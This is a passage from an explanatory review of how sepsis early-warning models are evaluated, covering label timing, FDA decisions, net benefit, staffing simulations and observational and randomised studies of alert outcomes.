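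Yet when Lyu and colleagues wrote treatments into the records, the simulator did well on only some of the checks. It reproduced drugs' side effects, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurements that a treatment is meant to correct, the right treatment and its opposite moved the forecast in the same direction. They suggest that the simulator uses a treatment order as a sign of illness. For example, doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so a model can learn to predict low blood pressure after a vasopressor. Organ-Agents learned from the same kind of records and could have the same fault, which would not show in its AUROCs.

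Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. Researchers can simulate a trial's patients under both treatments and compare the simulated difference in outcomes with the real one. *Validation of a virtual patient and virtual trials method* did something similar with 211 patients from Glucontrol, a trial of two blood-sugar targets in intensive care. It built virtual patients from each group, simulated them under the other group's protocol and came within 1% to 10% of the clinical results. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* warns that researchers can cherry-pick the data for such comparisons, so they should choose the trials before seeing the simulator's results.

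They should also choose trials in which the treatment changed an outcome. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, a statement from a New Zealand research institute, reports a septic shock trial that compared early vasopressors and less fluid with a fluids-first approach. Survival at 90 days was similar in both groups, so a simulator that ignored treatment would get this result right. But 5.0% of patients in the fluids-first group developed fluid on the lungs, compared with 0.6% in the other group, a difference that simulator would miss.

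Even a trial shows only average effects, and a simulator could match them while assigning the benefit to the wrong patients. To test individual effects, Li and colleagues added simulated doses to real records, along with responses of known size for each patient. They then used 16 standard methods to predict each patient's response to a course of treatment that no patient in the data had received. None did better than predicting no effect for everyone. A method given the form of the responses recovered part of the differences between patients, so the records contained some of the necessary information.

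## What evidence would show that the warnings can be relied on?

A stable AUROC leaves doubts about the label, the timing of the alerts and their usefulness. Physicians can resolve much of the doubt about labels and timing by reviewing records. A silent run in the hospital can show how many alerts staff would have to answer. To find out whether alerts help, researchers must compare patients' outcomes with and without them, and few have done so. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care measured clinical outcomes.

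### Judging patients without hindsight

Chart reviewers normally read a patient's whole record. If they know that the patient went into septic shock on Thursday, they may find signs of sepsis on Tuesday that no doctor could have recognised at the time. Yang and colleagues propose showing reviewers only the information available at a given moment. In their example, reviewers assess a patient three days after pancreas surgery. They see the drain output and the test results available by 6 a.m., and decide whether the patient is departing from the expected recovery. They don't see the model's scores, the later care or the eventual diagnosis, and they judge patients with and without later complications in mixed order. To keep later information from influencing earlier judgements, researchers can reveal the record in stages and lock each answer before showing more, or give different moments of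 one patient's stay to different reviewers.

Suppose reviewers judge a patient's record as it stood at hours 4 and 8. They see no sign of sepsis at hour 4 but enough evidence at hour 8, and the treating doctor orders the first culture at hour 11. The meaning of the model's first alert then depends on when it comes:

| First alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Hour 3 | A prediction, made before there was enough evidence to recognise sepsis |
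| Hour 6 | Unclear, because sepsis became recognisable at some point between hours 4 and 8 |
| Hour 9 | Recognition two hours before the doctor's order |
| Hour 12 | Too late to precede the doctor's order |

Yang and colleagues set three tests for any model that is supposed to recognise deterioration before clinicians do:

1. Reviewers can judge reliably, from the information available at the time, whether a patient has deteriorated.
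2. The model's scores match those judgements. Researchers check discrimination, calibration and the number of false alerts per patient-day.
3. The model's first alert comes before the first recorded sign that clinicians suspected something, such as a culture order. Researchers repeat this test with other plausible signs.

Labels based on reviewers' judgments would remove a doubt that no Sepsis-3 label can, because reviewers can judge a patient septic even if nobody took a culture. A model's alert for such a patient could then count as correct. The measured warning time also couldn't be hours longer merely because the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria late.

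The method has limits. Reviewers see only what staff recorded, so they, like the model, may rate a tired elderly patient with no blood tests as low risk. Many patients arrive already septic, and for them nobody can tell when sepsis first became recognisable. Physicians also often disagree about sepsis, so the first test could fail before anyone examines the model. The reviewing is laborious, since two reviewers judging 200 patients at six moments each would make 2,400 judgements. Yang and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample, with a second reviewer for part of it. They present a framework without data, so their work does not yet show whether any sepsis model would pass.

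### What US regulators accepted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already accepted judgements that physicians made with hindsight as a reference standard for sepsis software. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore and created a new category of device for it. In April 2026 it cleared a continuous monitor from Bayesian Health as "substantially equivalent" to the ImmunoScore. The table draws on the FDA's decision summary for the ImmunoScore, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces, and on Bayesian Health's summary for its monitor, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter.

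| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Any adult in acute care |
| Output | One score per order | A flag that can appear at any time during the stay |
| Reference standard | Three physicians applying Sepsis-3 to the full record | A program to screen out clear negatives, then physicians |
| Test data | 746 patients, three hospitals | 7,732 encounters, four hospitals |
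| Target | AUROC above 0.75 | At least 80% agreement on both septic and non-septic encounters, allowing for chance |
| Result | AUROC 0.81 | 79.4% of septic encounters flagged, 89.5% of the others not flagged |

For the ImmunoScore, three physicians decided whether each patient had an infection, whether organs were failing, and whether the infection had caused the failure. A labelling program doesn't check that cause. The physicians all agreed on only about 71% of patients. The AUROC of 0.81 uses the majority's verdict, and it rises to 0.84 without the disputed cases, which are probably the hardest.

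This is good evidence about the label but little evidence about early warning. Doctors use the ImmunoScore after ordering a blood culture, so they already suspect sepsis. Of the 151 patients who had sepsis within 24 hours, 99 already had it when the result came back. The score did provide some information about the other 52, placing 39 of them in the two highest of its four risk categories. The evaluation was also less independent than the FDA's summary suggests. The summary describes the three hospitals in the evaluation as separate from those used for training and tuning, but lists two of them among the hospitals that supplied tuning patients.

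Bayesian Health tested its monitor on a broader population, of whom about 3% had sepsis. A program first identified encounters with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians judged the rest without knowing the program's result, and also checked some of the encounters it had labeled negative. The company's target was for the monitor to classify more than 80% of both septic and non-septic encounters correctly, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. For septic encounters, the interval was 74.2% to 84.6%, so the monitor missed the target. The FDA cleared it based on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags.

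A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, before or after. The summary doesn't break the flags down by timing or compare them with the first culture or antibiotic order. The monitor's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, so it may be picking up clinicians' own suspicions. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials describe the monitor as the first FDA-cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinical suspicion. The clearance lets hospitals use it on patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, but the published results don't establish that its flags come before clinicians suspect sepsis.

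### A silent run in the hospital

In a silent run, the model scores current patients through the hospital's own computer systems, but staff don't see the results. This tests the model on live data, which are often messier than old data. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 2:00 and the result reaches the model at 3:10. A study that stamps the result with the time of the blood draw would credit the model with an alert 70 minutes before it could have given one. Because staff don't see the alerts in a silent run, the alerts also can't influence the labels.

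Hospitals can use the same run to check calibration. According to the ImmunoScore's instructions, a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% probability of sepsis, even though its developers calibrated the model on their training patients. If a hospital has a trustworthy way to decide who had sepsis, it can measure how common sepsis is among its own patients who score around 20. It can then adjust the scores or choose a different alert threshold before anyone relies on them.

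The silent run also shows how much work the alerts would create. Bayesian Health's monitor produced 1,895 flags in its test, about one for every four encounters. Only 221 were correct, so there were between seven and eight incorrect flags for each correct one. The ratio is lower when counted by encounter, because the monitor flagged 185 septic patients and 784 others, or about four others for each septic patient.

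### Net benefit

Whether 185 correct alerts are worth 784 false ones depends on how bad a false alert is. Net benefit, which Dutta and colleagues also used, weights the two counts accordingly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, and n is the number of patients. The hospital chooses p, the lowest risk of sepsis at which it considers a response worthwhile. If it would check at most ten patients without sepsis to find one with it, p is 1/11 and each false positive counts for a tenth of a true positive. An alert system should at least have a higher net benefit than checking everyone or never responding, which has a net benefit of zero.

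With that weight, the monitor's net benefit is (185 − 78.4)/7,732 = 0.0138, equivalent to finding about 14 septic patients per 1,000 encounters with no false alarms. Checking everyone would have a negative net benefit. But a hospital willing to check only four patients without sepsis for each septic patient found would do better to ignore the monitor, because it raises 4.2 false alarms for each case it finds.

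The answer also depends on what one counts. The next table keeps the weight at one tenth, and its last row assumes, for illustration, that doctors were already treating 120 of the 185 patients when the flag appeared.

| Counting method | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each encounter once | 185 | 784 | 13.8 |
| Every incorrect flag separately | 185 | 1,674 | 2.3 |
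| Each encounter once, only patients not yet treated as true positives | 65 | 784 | −1.7 |

Net benefit is more informative than AUROC for a hospital choosing a threshold, but it uses the same labels. A warning counts as a true positive even if the patient was wrongly labelled septic or doctors had already recognised the sepsis, unless researchers exclude those patients.

### When staff can't answer every alert

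Net benefit assumes that staff respond to every alert. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, examined what happens when they can't. They used records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to compare version 2 of the Epic model with a gradient-boosting model they had trained. Both models predicted whether a patient would meet ASE, the CDC's surveillance definition, within eight hours. The Epic model had the higher AUROC, 0.826 against 0.806.

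The researchers then simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients during a shift but has time to check only some of them. A flagged patient has a 60% chance of being put forward for a check, and an unflagged one has a 10% chance, for example because a nurse is worried. If there are more requests than time slots, the simulation assigns the slots at random.

Under these assumptions, flagging more patients makes each flagged patient less likely to be checked. Suppose the assistant can check ten patients. If the model flags 80, there will be about 60 requests (48 for flagged patients and 12 for the others), and each flagged patient will have only a 10% chance of being checked. If the model flags ten, there will be about 25 requests, and the chance rises to 24%. A hospital with little staff time therefore needs a model that ranks septic patients at the very top, and how well it ranks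 the remaining patients hardly matters.

When Chan and colleagues set each model's threshold at its best value and the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUROC found on average 13% more septic patients than the Epic model, and up to 23% more. The Epic model's AUROC was higher because AUROC gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that such a hospital would never use. The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. Two fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients whatever the staffing, found up to 40% fewer septic patients than the best threshold.

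The size of these effects depends on the 60% and 10%, which are a clinician's estimates, not measurements. Staff might go to the highest-scoring patients first, which would reduce the crowding. The researchers simulated this too, and their recommended threshold still worked well except when there was very little staff time. The example shows that a hospital can't choose between two models by AUROC alone, but a simulated check doesn't show whether a patient recovers.

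### Comparing patients' outcomes

Death in hospital is a useful outcome to measure because it doesn't depend on the Sepsis-3 definition. If an alert reduces deaths, it has helped patients, regardless of its AUROC.

The largest observational study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert within three hours.

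Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and didn't measure the effect of having the system. Clinicians may respond faster to patients with a typical infection, who are easier to treat, or on shifts with enough staff, when all care is better. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for everything that affects how quickly a doctor responds. The result is compatible with a real benefit but doesn't establish its size.

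*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) compared care before and after two emergency departments at UC San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses. The data covered 705 days before the alerts began and 145 days after. The system produced fewer than two alerts per nurse per month. In more than half of cases, nurses responded that they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner.

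Among patients who met Sepsis-3, mortality was 10.3% before the alerts and 9.5% with them. The researchers' statistical model predicted 11.4% without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so they estimate that the alerts reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. More than half of that estimate depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The prediction may be right, since the alert period ran from December to April and the model adjusted for seasonal effects and severity, but the study had no hospital without alerts over the same months to check it against. The improvement was statistically significant in only one of the two departments.

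### How the label returns

Counting deaths only among patients with a Sepsis-3 label brings back the problem that using mortality was supposed to avoid, because the alert can change who gets the label. Suppose a hospital labels 100 patients septic and ten die. After it introduces an alert, doctors take cultures and start antibiotics for 20 more patients with mild illness, who now also meet the definition but would have recovered anyway. Mortality falls from 10% to 8.3%, although the same ten patients die.

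Something like this could have happened in San Diego. The number of patients who met Sepsis-3 rose from about 7.2 a day before the alerts to 7.9 a day afterwards. If the additional patients had all been mild cases who survived, mortality would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% even if the alerts had saved no lives. Deaths among labelled patients hardly changed, going from roughly 0.74 a day to 0.75.

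The rise could have an innocent explanation, such as winter infections. The median SOFA score and lactate were the same in both periods, which makes a large influx of milder cases less likely, though one extra patient in ten wouldn't change a median much. We can't tell from the data what caused the rise. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

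### Randomised trials

Randomisation removes the doubt about whether patients with alerts differed from the others to begin with. Three trials of predictive sepsis models had encouraging results, but all were small:

- A trial with 142 patients found lower mortality and shorter stays with a machine-learning alert for severe sepsis, according to Boussina and colleagues.
- In a single emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with version 1 of the Epic model and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.
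- In a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, although the model had an AUROC of 0.93.

The figures for the second and third trials come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Together, the two trials are a good reason not to judge a system by its AUROC. Version 1 of the Epic model did poorly in several external validations, yet patients seem to have benefited when a pharmacist received its warnings. The Thai model ranked patients very well, but most of them were already getting antibiotics quickly, which left little room for improvement.

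Both of these trials analysed only patients with sepsis, but an alert can change who gets that diagnosis. The Thai analysis included 256 patients in the alert group and 318 in the other. This imbalance could have arisen by chance or from different numbers of patients being treated, but it makes it harder to rule out that the groups contained different kinds of cases.

The SCREEN trial avoided this problem by counting deaths among all patients on the wards. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert began in silent mode on every ward. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in random order, until it was visible on all 45. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with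 visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

This is the strongest evidence so far that a sepsis alert can save lives, but the alert used qSOFA, the three-item bedside checklist, rather than a machine-learning model. Since qSOFA picks up many kinds of serious illness, patients may have benefited because staff noticed deterioration sooner, whether or not it was sepsis. The trial also found harms, including more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotic treatment.

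The estimate also depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time, because visible alerts became more common as the pandemic went on. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients.

A trial that compares deaths among all patients must be very large. If 3% of patients have sepsis and an alert lowers their mortality from 12% to 10%, overall mortality falls by 0.06 percentage points. With an overall death rate of 3%, a trial would need more than a million patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. Researchers could instead run the model in both groups, show its alerts in only one, and compare deaths among patients who trigger a first alert. Patients enter this comparison before staff see any alert, so staff responses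 can't affect who is included. A third group with visible qSOFA alerts would show whether a machine-learning model saves more lives than a checklist.
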